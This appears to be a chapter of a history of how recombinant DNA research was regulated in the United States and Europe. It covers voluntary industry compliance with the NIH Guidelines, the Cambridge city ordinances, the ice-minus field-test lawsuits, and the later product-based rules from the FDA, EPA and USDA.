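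Fredrickson was later pleased that the RAC had helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory. Companies that went to the RAC got a quick answer and could show customers, neighbors and regulators that a federal committee had looked at their plans. The RAC learned about industrial work it could not otherwise have seen. But it saw only what companies chose to bring, and it had no way to check that a factory operated as its owner had described.

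The scheme lasted longer than the circumstances that led to it. The Guidelines published in the Federal Register (1994), the US government's official journal, still contained a section headed "Voluntary Compliance".

### Why a company would volunteer

The most practical reason to comply was that a drug company needed the FDA's permission to sell its product. Califano had also asked the FDA to help extend the Guidelines to industry. A company planning to seek FDA approval for bacterial insulin had little to gain by first ignoring the NIH, which was part of the same department.

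Companies also had reason to fear legislation. Bad behavior by firms might have revived the bills that had just died in Congress, and taking part in a voluntary system gave companies a good argument against a compulsory one. Genentech's general counsel recalled that the company looked for space in industrial South San Francisco because it expected other towns to demand regulation. One of its attorneys told the *New York Times* in 1982 that "Draconian regulatory measures" did not serve the industry.

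Companies may also have followed the rules because they feared lawsuits. The lawyers at Asilomar had warned scientists that an injured person could sue for negligence, and a company that had ignored a published national safety standard would have had trouble defending itself before a jury. Its insurer would probably have considered this risk before the company did. This motive is an inference from the law, since the historical accounts do not quote executives or insurers about it.

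Certain local governments and federal agencies required some companies to follow the NIH Guidelines, so compliance was not always voluntary. Landlords could require it too. When a new firm called the Genetics Institute wanted laboratory space in Boston in the early 1980s, the hospital that owned the building promised worried neighbors that it would write the Guidelines into the lease.

Complying also took little effort once NIH had exempted most experiments, which happened around the time the number of companies was rising.

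### When the scientists had companies too

In 1974 the signers of the Berg letter could present themselves as researchers giving something up. By the end of 1980 at least three of the eleven had ties to biotechnology companies. Boyer had founded Genentech, Cohen advised the Berkeley firm Cetus, and Berg was involved with DNAX, as was his Stanford colleague Arthur Kornberg. DNAX was started in 1980 and soon bought by the drug maker Schering-Plough. Others close to the debate also had company ties. Gilbert was at Biogen, and Mark Ptashne, who had defended recombinant DNA research at the Cambridge hearings, founded the Genetics Institute while chairing his department at Harvard.

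The scientists' commercial ties differed. Cohen spent the late 1970s campaigning against federal legislation and, according to Yi, avoided a larger commercial role because it would have damaged his credibility. He at first gave up his personal royalties from the patent but decided a few years later to accept them. Boyer gave his royalties to his university department but made a fortune from Genentech. Reimers guessed that Berg and Kornberg had earned much more from DNAX than Cohen had from the patent by then. He admitted that he was estimating backwards and felt "a little cynical" about critics of patents who later joined companies.

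Two legal changes in 1980 encouraged this movement. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, the Supreme Court let General Electric patent a bacterium it had altered to break down oil. Stanford had dropped its claim to recombinant organisms while the case was undecided, but later won patents on them in 1984 and 1988. The Bayh–Dole Act, for which Reimers had lobbied, gave universities the first option on inventions they made with federal money. Universities had previously petitioned for one invention at a time or relied on agreements negotiated with individual agencies. The health department had 72 such agreements in 1978.

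In March 1978 NIH tied its containment condition for licensees to its patent agreements with universities. Once Bayh–Dole gave universities patent rights by law rather than by agreement, that condition probably covered fewer and fewer inventions.

Yi argues that patents and profits pulled leading molecular biologists away from questions of public health, and that the drive for private ownership contributed to the looser rules. The dates support part of this, since Berg wanted to dissolve the RAC in 1980, the year DNAX began. But the RAC had proposed much looser rules before Genentech announced any product, so money doesn't explain well why the scientists' opinions began to change. It did give outsiders a reason to stop taking those opinions on trust, since the people who advised the government on risk increasingly had commercial interests in the technology.

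Money also weakened the Guidelines more directly, because NIH's power depended on how much of the field it paid for. Walters reports that in American health research as a whole, federal spending nearly doubled between 1986 and 1995, from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while industry's tripled, from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion. The shift was more extreme in recombinant DNA, where Scheffler estimates that commercial applications soon accounted for at least 95 percent of the technique's use.

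### What the companies actually did

The best evidence comes from *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. In May 1987 GAO sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 institutional biosafety committees registered with NIH, and 261 replied. Of those who replied, 205 worked for universities and other institutions that had to follow the Guidelines, and 56 worked for companies that generally followed them by choice.

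| What committee chairs reported | Companies | Institutions bound by the Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Committee had adopted emergency plans | 73% | 41% |
| Program to monitor workers' health | 66% | 30% |
| Research rules stricter than NIH's | 50% | 20% |
| Containment raised above NIH's requirement | 36% | 19% |
| Open meetings encouraged | 0% | 9% |
| Work that needed review was at least somewhat likely to escape the committee's notice | 26% | 35% |

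The companies did better than the universities on almost every safety measure, probably for practical reasons. A manufacturer may already have a safety department and staff used to following written procedures, while a professor can regard a biosafety committee as an intrusion. Companies also had more to lose from an accident. The exception was openness, as no company committee encouraged the public to attend.

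Companies accepted outsiders on their committees, as the Guidelines required, and 63 percent of company chairs said these members raised scientific issues that would otherwise have gone unmentioned, compared with 42 percent of chairs at the other institutions. Nearly all the chairs surveyed rejected the idea that outsiders threatened trade secrets, although fear of losing them was a standing argument for keeping the public out.

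These numbers come from people assessing their own committees. GAO promised them confidentiality, which should have encouraged frank answers, and a quarter of the company chairs admitted that their committees might miss some experiments. But GAO did not inspect the companies' laboratories to check their answers. Companies also had less to comply with by 1987, when only about 16 percent of the research covered by the 1976 rules still needed a committee's approval. GAO called the field's safety record exemplary but warned that it did not show how well the committees had done their job, because many scientists thought the work carried little risk to begin with.

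The larger problem is that the survey covered only companies that had registered a committee with NIH. GAO combined three sources of industry data and estimated that these were only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research. They had registered voluntarily, so they were probably the more careful half, and the survey's findings cannot be extended to the rest. At least one case suggests that some firms hoped to avoid supervision. Cetus had put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville, next to Berkeley, to escape regulation. When Emeryville passed its own rules, the company stayed, hoping, by Scheffler's account, that the town would not enforce them.

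The evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that companies with a drug to get past the FDA or a reputation to protect took the Guidelines seriously and often went beyond them. NIH did not even have the names of committee chairs in the other half of the industry to whom GAO could send a questionnaire.

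## Why did Massachusetts towns make the guidelines law while Washington relaxed them?

Residents' fear of gene splicing led Massachusetts communities to start regulating it, but the biotechnology industry kept the regulation going. Cambridge wrote the NIH Guidelines into city law in 1977, mainly to control Harvard and MIT. From 1981, it required companies to get a permit before splicing genes there, so city officials had a list of these companies, which NIH lacked. Dozens of other Massachusetts communities later did something similar, most of them after NIH had exempted the bulk of the research from its rules.

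### A notice in the classifieds

In February 1976 Harvard used a classified notice in the *Cambridge Chronicle* to announce a public meeting. According to the notice, the university would seek a grant to "renovate" space for research on animal cells, tumors, viruses and plasmids. It did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest grade, inside its biology building.

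The first objections came from people who worked at Harvard. According to Scheffler's history of the Boston area, the biologist Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if Harvard built the laboratory, and his colleague Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors might catch something. A Harvard committee on controversial research reviewed the plan, and worried scientists invited a city councilor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch. The committee approved the experiments on June 4. Its chairman, Francis Pipkin, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Rosovsky Approves DNA Research Lab* that there was "no evidence from which to decide" but no reason to think the work was "ultra-dangerous".

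Four days later a local weekly, the *Boston Phoenix*, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and a secretary showed the article to Mayor Alfred Vellucci. He knew no molecular biology, but he had been fighting Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. His voters lived in industrial East Cambridge, where people had long resented having no say over nearby workplaces. He suspected that his own father had died of a disease caught at work. In the article, the head of Harvard's biohazards committee said that if an organism escaped, "we might as well be talking about the world" and not just Cambridge. The city manager saw no need for the city to get involved, because nobody had raised a health issue.

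### How a research question became a health question

Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held the first hearing on June 23, 1976, the day NIH issued its Guidelines. High school students opened it by singing "This Land Is Your Land". Vellucci asked whether a P4 laboratory in an unpopulated part of the country would be safer than a P3 laboratory in one of the most crowded cities in the nation. When a Harvard biochemist offered assurances, Vellucci recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River, where the city's sewers overflowed. Science for the People, the group whose open letter the Asilomar participants had mostly ignored, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow toward a daycare center.

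Vellucci's intervention was theatrical, but it also changed who had legal authority. The scientists at Asilomar and NIH had asked how to keep organisms inside a laboratory, while Vellucci asked about drains, air and neighbors, matters cities already regulated. Massachusetts law let towns remove or prevent "nuisances, sources of filth and causes of sickness", whoever was responsible for them. A city that judged the research hazardous could therefore forbid it to anyone within its limits, including companies outside NIH's authority.

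Scientists elsewhere were claiming a right to free inquiry. *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* (Berger, 1978), a law review article by an assistant attorney general of New York, explains that they were alarmed because governments had previously intervened when someone proposed to apply a new technology, while the new laws would regulate the search for knowledge itself. Treating the laboratory as a possible source of disease weakened that objection, since health codes applied to factories regardless of the value of their work.

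Watson and Berg wrote to Vellucci because they feared he would ban the research completely, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a 2025 history in German, but they did not change his mind. On July 7 the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It applied only to experiments that needed P3 or P4 laboratories, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time, though later accounts often describe a halt to all recombinant DNA work. The council extended the moratorium twice, to a total of seven months.

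### The citizens' court

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. The City of Cambridge (1976) published his reasons for choosing its members. He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists, because the issue had reached the city through scientists' disagreement about the hazards and he doubted he could find any who were still undecided.

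He chose residents from different parts of the city, including a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor who ran a business, and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who later became a leading critic of Asilomar's narrow agenda. None did research in molecular biology. One, John Brusch, was a physician certified in infectious diseases, the kind of specialist Fredrickson later wished had been consulted more in writing the NIH Guidelines.

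The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for reports. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard at least 35 people over 75 hours and deliberated for another 25. Members thought of themselves as a court and wanted proof that the research was safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". Nobody could have met that standard literally in 1976, because the direct experiments on risk had not yet been done. The board approved the research unanimously and made up for the missing proof with extra precautions.

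In its report, which reached the council in January 1977, the board said that scientists should not settle the risks and benefits within "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". It also argued that its members had an advantage over scientists because they had never worried about universities losing grants or researchers leaving town. But it declined to consider the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which it considered outside its task. A panel of citizens that included Krimsky thus excluded almost the same questions as the Asilomar organizers had. It had little choice, since the city's power covered public health but not the ethics of redesigning life.

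### What the ordinance added

The council voted on February 7, 1977. Vellucci proposed a complete ban and lost. He then joined the other eight councilors in voting for the board's rules, but filed an affidavit recording that he still opposed them. Ackermann, who had steered the rules through, argued that the city could not stop the research because scientists would "do it in their basements in Belmont", as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

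Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required "strict conformity" with the NIH Guidelines and added requirements beyond them.

| | NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Researchers with federal money | Everyone in the city |
| Penalty | Loss of the grant | $200 a day, and possible closure of the laboratory |
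| Most hazardous work allowed | P4 | P3 with an EK2 organism |
| Weakened organisms (EK2) | Required for some experiments | Required for everything done at P3 |
| Institution's safety committee | No seat reserved for technicians or residents | Had to include a technician and a resident approved by the city |
| Workers' health | Report serious accidents and illnesses to NIH | Also try to detect the organisms in workers' guts, and report any unusual illness to the city |

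The board had borrowed the EK2 rule from a University of Michigan study. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, thought the rule excessive and said the board's precautions would be safe enough for P4 experiments. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that Daniel Hayes, the former mayor and now the board's chairman, answered that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and the EK2 rule would then already be in place. NIH lowered containment for most experiments less than two years later.

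The ordinance also guarded against federal relaxation. If NIH lowered an experiment's containment below its 1976 level, a new Cambridge Biohazards Committee had to approve the change before researchers in the city could use it.

The ordinance ruled out both routes NIH had left open for cloning unsorted DNA from an adult monkey. David Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that he could not do work that was "legal by NIH" standards, and wrote, "We need to be cloning now." MIT had a P3 laboratory, but Harvard's was still under construction, so Harvard biologists borrowed benches at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor or farther away. Melvin Chalfen, the city's health commissioner, conceded that the biologists felt handicapped, but wrote that a lack of safe enough organisms was "a motivation to create them".

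### Biogen asks for rules

By 1980 the Cambridge system was close to collapse. The Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that its chair expected to have no properly constituted committee. The council had also accidentally repealed the recombinant DNA rules in 1978 while passing another ordinance. Nobody seems to have noticed until Biogen, which Walter Gilbert had helped found, wrote to ask about opening a laboratory.

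Biogen had reason to go elsewhere because one investor warned that the Cambridge committee would limit its work. The company told the city that Cambridge was "only a preference".

Scheffler found a different view in Biogen's internal papers. The company's American scientific advisers insisted that the laboratory be close to MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge. Its finance chief had found no suitable site in neighboring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden were uneasy about the work. Cambridge had stricter rules than those places, but it had already been through its dispute over the research, whereas one might break out in a surrounding town after Biogen had built there. Lipson (2003) wrote in *The Cambridge Model* that Biogen officials named the established review process as part of the city's appeal. A company might say that to any host, and Lipson ran the city's environmental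 health office, but Biogen's private documents support his account.

The council revived the review board in November 1980 to study manufacturing, which the 1977 rules had not anticipated. A former member of the board, speaking as "Mrs. Average Citizen", said that she and her neighbors were "very, very frightened". The board found that many buildings near the site sent their sewage through wooden pipes that were more than a century old and known for leaking into basements.

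Biogen agreed to sterilize its waste before it reached any pipe, and it accepted health monitoring for its workers, city inspections, and fees to pay for them. But it refused to let the city reconsider its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the building and feared that the city could withdraw the permit at any review.

The council gave way on that point and substituted an annual inspection. It made companies pay for a professional enforcement staff and required Harvard to contribute. Councilor Saundra Graham defended the terms in The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, saying "you cannot leave it up to private industry to regulate themselves." The ordinance passed 8–1 in April 1981, with Vellucci against. That month, Baltimore and Allan Campbell asked the RAC to make the NIH Guidelines voluntary.

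The arrangement soon survived an accident. In June 1982, while Biogen was negotiating over a pilot plant that would grow cultures 100 times larger than the city's rules allowed, a technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. Biogen's president had to sample water from the sewers and answer pointed questions from city officials. The plant still opened in 1983.

### The Genetics Institute looks for a town without rules

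Mark Ptashne's company, the Genetics Institute, tried the opposite approach. In late 1980 it chose an old silversmiths' building in Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA ordinance because no university there did such work. The company wrote to the city that "left wing radicals" and publicity-seeking politicians had invented the danger. Ptashne said he was willing to swallow anything his laboratory made.

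About 200 residents came to discuss the plan in January 1981. One alderman said that if the research had frightened scientists five years earlier, "how do you think it feels to people in Somerville?" The city refused a permit and considered banning the technique, and the company withdrew.

The Genetics Institute next tried a hospital building in Boston, which also had no rules on recombinant DNA. Residents of neighboring Mission Hill had learned to organize during a years-long fight against a diesel power plant meant to serve the hospitals. They wanted Boston to monitor the sewers of every laboratory that used recombinant DNA. After heavy lobbying by the city's researchers, Boston adopted rules much like those in Cambridge. The company opened its laboratory there but had no room to manufacture, and in 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

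By then Cambridge wanted biotechnology companies. It had lost much of its manufacturing, and a 1980 state law had capped property taxes, which made new commercial buildings attractive to city governments. Cambridge had cleared land across the street from Biogen in the 1960s for a NASA headquarters that never came. No residents appeared in May 1982 to oppose Biogen's pilot plant. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that Vellucci promised to "roast" him at the public hearing but told him privately, "I want you here."

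### Lenders, landlords and a model ordinance

A company that had its permit still had to pay for a building. Laboratories could cost four times as much as ordinary offices and were hard to convert to other uses. Venture capitalists wanted to spend their money on scientists, so companies turned to banks, but the banks saw years of losses and no products. The finance chief of Vertex, a Cambridge drug company, complained that banks would lend to a pizzeria that had positive cash flow.

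Lenders could find out whether neighbors were likely to block a company's building, though they could do little about the risk that its drug would fail. Banks and landlords began asking the Cambridge committee for documents showing that a company had gone through the city's approval process, and the permit became part of a young company's credit file. In December 1985 the company Repligen asked for its final inspection before January 23, the date by which its business plan promised a working laboratory. The committee inspected on January 21.

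The biotechnology industry came to promote local rules. Eleven companies founded the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council in 1984 to lobby the federal government, but it soon turned to local politics. A 1990 survey found that two-thirds of companies worried about local regulation and wanted a smooth process above all. The council offered towns a model ordinance based on the NIH Guidelines and Cambridge's law. In 2009 it began rating communities from bronze to platinum on their readiness for biotechnology, and the clearest way to reach platinum was to pass an ordinance like Cambridge's. By 2024, about ninety Massachusetts communities had recombinant DNA rules.

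The model ordinance also moved approval of new laboratories from public hearings to a town's board of health, so residents had less chance to do what the people of Somerville had done. That was much of its appeal to lenders. Science for the People had demanded public participation, but the rules that eventually spread left these decisions to officials.

The rules kept some force in Cambridge. Companies must send the city the minutes of their safety committees and reapply if they move a laboratory or change its containment level. Cambridge Day (2026) reported that 130 biotechnology companies held permits. In 1993 the city dropped its special permits for large-scale work, and it now adopts NIH's amendments automatically unless the health commissioner acts within sixty days. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (1993) also provides that if NIH abolishes its Guidelines, the last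 version will remain in force in the city. A nearly identical ordinance had much less effect in Boston, where Lipson wrote that the standing committee had lapsed by 2003. When Boston University planned a biodefense laboratory, it could largely set the terms of the debate.

### Was Massachusetts a special case?

Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the most restrictive biosafety ordinance in the country unexpectedly "anchored the industry" in Cambridge. California's experience is hard to reconcile with this view. Genentech and Cetus chose their sites to avoid local rules, and a 1988 study of the state found that companies preferred lenient or indifferent towns. The San Francisco Bay Area still became a leading center of biotechnology, and in 1982 the *New York Times* attributed the industry's faster early growth in California to looser regulation.

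The industry could therefore grow without settled rules, and Cambridge's success doesn't show that such rules were enough. The city also had Harvard, MIT and several major research hospitals nearby, which Biogen's advisers put first. There is much better evidence that the rules helped Cambridge win against Somerville, Malden and Boston for companies that had already decided to be near Harvard and MIT. Those towns had no rules, but they had residents who remembered the 1976 hearings and might object at any time.

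The rules had also become less burdensome by the time companies arrived, because Cambridge had tied them to the NIH Guidelines and NIH had removed most of the burden by 1982. Robert Neer, who helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that they "turned out to be pretty easy to follow". Biogen might have been less keen on Cambridge if the 1977 restrictions had still applied in full.

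The towns' legal power to regulate the research was also uncertain for years, and officials in Boston and Somerville doubted that they had it. The state's highest court settled the question in the mid-1980s, in a case about toxic chemicals that the consulting firm Arthur D. Little was testing for the Defense Department. The court held that federal law did not override stricter local health rules and that a health authority did not have to give its reasons.

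Few places outside Massachusetts did the same. Cambridge Day reports that eight other cities and two states passed laws on DNA research, and Scheffler expects that other regions took different paths. Companies in Massachusetts sought local rules because they wanted to stay near two universities whose neighbors had already shown they could stop a laboratory. A company that could find a town without rules or objectors had little reason to ask for an ordinance.

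## Who took over when engineered organisms reached farms and markets?

Cambridge and NIH both wrote their rules to keep engineered organisms inside a building, so the rules were of little help when someone wanted to spray a bacterium on a potato field or sell an engineered tomato. Air locks cannot contain a microbe outdoors, and a farmer cannot use one that is too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Containment at any level, from P1 to P4, also could not show whether a drug worked or a food was safe to eat.

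In 1976 NIH banned all deliberate release of engineered organisms, though Fredrickson thought such releases were not yet feasible anyway. The 1978 revision let the NIH director make exceptions case by case on the RAC's advice. Fredrickson said he would ask the committee for standards for these decisions, but it still had none when applications began to arrive. The first approval, in August 1981, let Ronald Davis of Stanford, who had signed the Berg letter in 1974, field-test engineered corn. In April 1983 NIH approved a Cornell University test of tomato and tobacco plants. Technical problems stopped both the Stanford and Cornell tests.

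### Bacteria that do not start frost

Many plants can cool a few degrees below freezing without damage, because water needs something to start ice crystals. Some common leaf bacteria carry a protein that starts them. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for this protein from one strain. They hoped the altered bacteria, soon nicknamed "ice-minus", would crowd out the natural kind on potatoes, tomatoes and beans and protect the crops from light frosts.

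The researchers applied to NIH in September 1982. NIH announced the request in the Federal Register and invited comments but received none. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), RAC members asked that October why the researchers needed six sites, complained of missing information, and wondered about effects on rainfall, which also depends on ice crystals. They voted 7 to 5 for the test, with two abstentions, and the director postponed his decision. The researchers resubmitted the proposal with one site. In April 1983 the RAC voted 19 to 0 in favor, and the director approved the test on June 1.

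It would have been the first authorized release of an organism containing recombinant DNA. In September 1983 the Foundation on Economic Trends and two other environmental groups sued to stop it. The foundation was run by Jeremy Rifkin, who had led the chanting at the 1977 Academy forum.

### Two rulings against NIH

The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which had required NIH to study the environmental effects of its first Guidelines. If an agency is unsure whether an action needs such a study, it must write a shorter assessment to find out. NIH had written neither for the Berkeley test.

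In May 1984, days before the researchers planned to start the Berkeley test, Judge John Sirica of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked it in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*. He also barred NIH from approving any other release by the institutions it funded. He excluded proposals that private companies submitted voluntarily, because he doubted that he had jurisdiction over them.

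On February 27, 1985, the appeals court kept the ban on the Berkeley test but lifted the wider one, reasoning that NIH could still judge individual releases properly if it examined them closely enough. Judge J. Skelly Wright mainly criticized how NIH had handled the risk of dispersal. In its 1976 environmental study, NIH had warned that an escaped organism might find a niche and multiply, and that stopping the experiments would not then stop its spread. Yet the minutes of the RAC's 1983 meeting contained only one sentence on dispersal, in which a reviewer wrote that insects or wind might carry some bacteria away but that few would survive. He had taken it almost word for word from the researchers' application.

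The university argued that the bacteria were nothing new, since strains without the ice protein occur naturally and other scientists had made them with chemicals without causing harm. Wright answered by quoting the researchers' proposal, in which they promised that the engineered strain would have greater "genetic stability" and "competitive fitness" than the chemical mutants. They wanted a microbe that could outcompete its relatives outdoors, whereas in 1976 NIH had required certain experiments to use bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab.

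Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but had more sympathy for the RAC. He understood why scientists would vote unanimously to release organisms much like those already on the plants, and he blamed the Foundation for not responding when NIH asked for comments. He also thought the record contained evidence of environmental review, though it was hard to find. Neither judge found that the test was dangerous, but the court faulted NIH for failing to examine the environmental effects and record its conclusions.

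### What an advisory committee could not do

In February 1984, a House of Representatives subcommittee concluded that the RAC's limited expertise and jurisdiction restricted its ability to judge environmental hazards. The subcommittee wanted approvals to stop until several agencies had set up a joint panel.

The criticism of the RAC's expertise is only partly fair. Members raised sensible questions in 1982, and the test was cut from six sites to one because of their doubts. But they reviewed the proposal as scientists review a colleague's grant, and were satisfied once an answer seemed plausible. A court needed written reasons that outsiders could check. The NIH director had said that the RAC was "not constituted to interpret points of law", so nobody in the process was responsible for the legal question.

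NIH's lack of authority over companies was harder to fix. In June 1985 another federal judge held that NIH could review companies' proposals but did not have to, according to the Pink Sheet, a drug-industry newsletter. A company with a similar bacterium therefore faced different rules from the Berkeley researchers.

Advanced Genetic Sciences of Oakland, California, wanted to spray ice-minus bacteria on strawberries. It needed permission from the EPA, which treated the bacteria as a pesticide because they were meant to suppress other microbes that damage crops. The EPA issued an experimental permit in late 1985. Rifkin's foundation sued again, and this time it lost. ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), a digest of the case, records that on March 6, 1986, the court found the permit consistent with the federal pesticide law. The EPA was in a stronger position than NIH had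 been because its statute covered field tests no matter who paid for them, and courts had generally accepted its reviews in place of the studies required by the National Environmental Policy Act.

Unlike the RAC, which could only have complained, the EPA could also penalize the company. That same month it suspended the permit and fined the company after learning that employees had injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its building without authorization.

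Advanced Genetic Sciences regained its permit and finally sprayed its strawberries on April 24, 1987, in Brentwood, California. Intruders had pulled up many of the plants the night before. Lindow's team planted its treated potatoes at Tulelake, near the Oregon border, a few days later, almost four years after NIH first approved the work.

### Old laws for new organisms

The White House had started to sort out the agencies' roles in spring 1984, while Sirica was considering the case. On June 26, 1986, its Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), which concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate and that Congress did not need to write a new one. The framework argued that existing laws would protect the public sooner and give companies more certainty, and that no single statute could sensibly cover everything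 from vaccines to seeds. Another stated aim was to avoid holding back "an infant industry". In announcing the policy, the White House predicted that biotechnology would become a major industrial force (Reagan Library, 1986).

They assigned each product by its intended use, just as the government already did for products made in older ways.

| Product or activity | Lead agency | Main existing law |
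|---|---|---|
| Foods, drugs and medical devices | FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act |
| Engineered plants | USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) | Federal Plant Pest Act and Plant Quarantine Act |
| Microbes released as pesticides | EPA | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act |
| Microbes for most other industrial uses | EPA | Toxic Substances Control Act |
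| Workers' safety | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Occupational Safety and Health Act |

Agencies continued to oversee the laboratory research they funded, and NIH kept its Guidelines. But if a researcher also had to submit an experiment to another agency, NIH gained the option of accepting that agency's review instead of doing its own. Companies now had less reason to keep bringing their factory plans to the RAC.

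The plan left gaps between the agencies. Officials had first proposed a supervisory board for biotechnology, but they replaced it with a committee that could only coordinate the agencies' work (Hoffmann 1989). No single body took over the RAC's role of looking across the whole field. An ice-minus bacterium, a corn plant and a cheese enzyme now went to different offices that used different definitions.

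### Does the method matter?

The Framework's central principle was that regulators should judge a product by its characteristics and intended use, not by how it was made. Wolt and Wolf (2018), in *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, call this shift toward the product the Framework's most consequential result. It reversed the approach of the Asilomar scientists, who had made rules for a technique. Those rules covered anyone who spliced DNA, even to make something harmless, but not someone who bred a dangerous microbe by older methods.

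Supporters of the product principle point out that two identical plants carry identical risks, however they were made. Breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations, which can alter a plant in more places than a single spliced gene does. Opponents reply that splicing lets people make combinations that breeders could not, so there is less experience to draw on. They also argue that splicing is a practical trigger for regulation, because a regulator can easily find out whether someone spliced a gene but may not know in advance which traits will cause trouble.

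The ice-minus case partly supports each side. If a natural mutant without the ice protein is harmless, an engineered one with exactly the same properties should be too. But the Berkeley researchers were promising different properties, and judging the product requires examining those properties, which RAC members had barely discussed.

In practice, American regulators still considered how an organism was made when deciding what to examine. The EPA required notice of microbes that combined genes from different genera, most of which are engineered. APHIS's 1987 rules covered an engineered organism if the DNA, the recipient or the carrier came from a plant pest. The rules applied to many early engineered crops because scientists often used a bacterium that causes plant tumors to carry genes into plant cells. A breeder who produced the same trait by crossing plants needed no permission, and a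 company could in principle avoid the rules by engineering the same plant without any pest DNA.

The FDA followed the product principle most closely. In its 1992 policy on foods from new plant varieties, as Wolt and Wolf describe it, the agency treated engineered foods as substantially equivalent to foods already on sale. A company needed formal approval before selling one only if something about the food itself raised a safety question. Otherwise the FDA invited companies to consult it voluntarily. In 2001 it proposed requiring a safety assessment before marketing, but it had not acted on the proposal by 2018. The arrangement resembles companies' voluntary compliance with the NIH Guidelines, except that the FDA can act against an unsafe food already on sale, so a company that skips the consultation takes a legal risk.

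In 1992 the White House told agencies to regulate only risks that were "real and significant rather than hypothetical or remote". The 1974 Berg letter had been based on hypothetical risks. The intervening eighteen years of experience justified the change for most laboratory work, but provided much less evidence about engineered crops, which companies had not yet sold.

### Europe regulates the method

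European governments chose the opposite principle. On April 23, 1990, European Community ministers adopted two directives, which each member country had to write into its own law. One covered engineered microbes in laboratories and factories, and the other covered engineered organisms released into the environment or sold.

The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) defined a genetically modified organism as one whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. It listed techniques that counted and techniques that did not, and exempted some older methods with a long safety record. The law did not cover plants that gained a new trait through conventional crossing, but it generally covered those with a spliced-in gene.

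Anyone planning a field test had to send the national authority a technical file and a risk assessment, and wait for written consent. The authority had 90 days to answer. To sell the organism, a company needed further consent based on field results. If another member country objected to the sale, the European Commission, the Community's executive, would settle the matter. Once a product had consent, no country could block it on grounds the directive covered.

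The ministers gave two reasons for a special law. Living organisms might reproduce and cross borders, with effects that "may be irreversible", and different national rules would obstruct trade. The trade concern was a reason for a Community building a single market to adopt one procedure, but not for making that procedure depend on the technique. For that, the ministers relied on a principle of preventive action, which put them closer to the American scientists of 1975 than the American government was by then.

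### Courts and lawmakers swap the two approaches

American opponents of engineered crops kept using the environmental policy act, as Rifkin had. From 2007 they challenged USDA's decision to deregulate an alfalfa that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, and the case reached the Supreme Court. USDA had to prepare a full environmental study, which drew 135,000 public comments, before it fully deregulated the alfalfa in 2011. Wolt and Wolf credit such challenges with making USDA's assessments more thorough and open.

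USDA had meanwhile tried to rewrite its 1987 rules. It withdrew a 2008 proposal after receiving more than 88,300 comments and started again. In May 2020 it issued a rule that focused on the plant's own properties and exempted certain changes that conventional breeding could also produce. By late 2024 it had exempted at least 99 plants under the new system, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra.

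The National Family Farm Coalition and other public-interest groups sued, and on December 2, 2024, Judge James Donato of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down the rule in *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (2024). He found that the department had acted arbitrarily, partly because it had not dealt with conflicting scientific evidence about the breeding exemption. Wright had found a similar weakness in 1985. In both cases, officials may have had a defensible conclusion but had not shown how they dealt with evidence against it. Donato did not apply his decision retroactively, and APHIS (2024) confirmed that its earlier exemptions and active permits remained valid.

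The ruling restored the pre-2020 regulations, including their plant-pest test, and USDA amended its published rules to match in June 2025. The department was still using the older system this year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA’s Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026). A developer must again ask for a permit, give notice if the plant qualifies for a simpler procedure, or petition USDA to declare that the plant poses no pest risk. APHIS announced another petition, for an engineered corn, on November 9, 2026, according to Bergeson's *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (2026).

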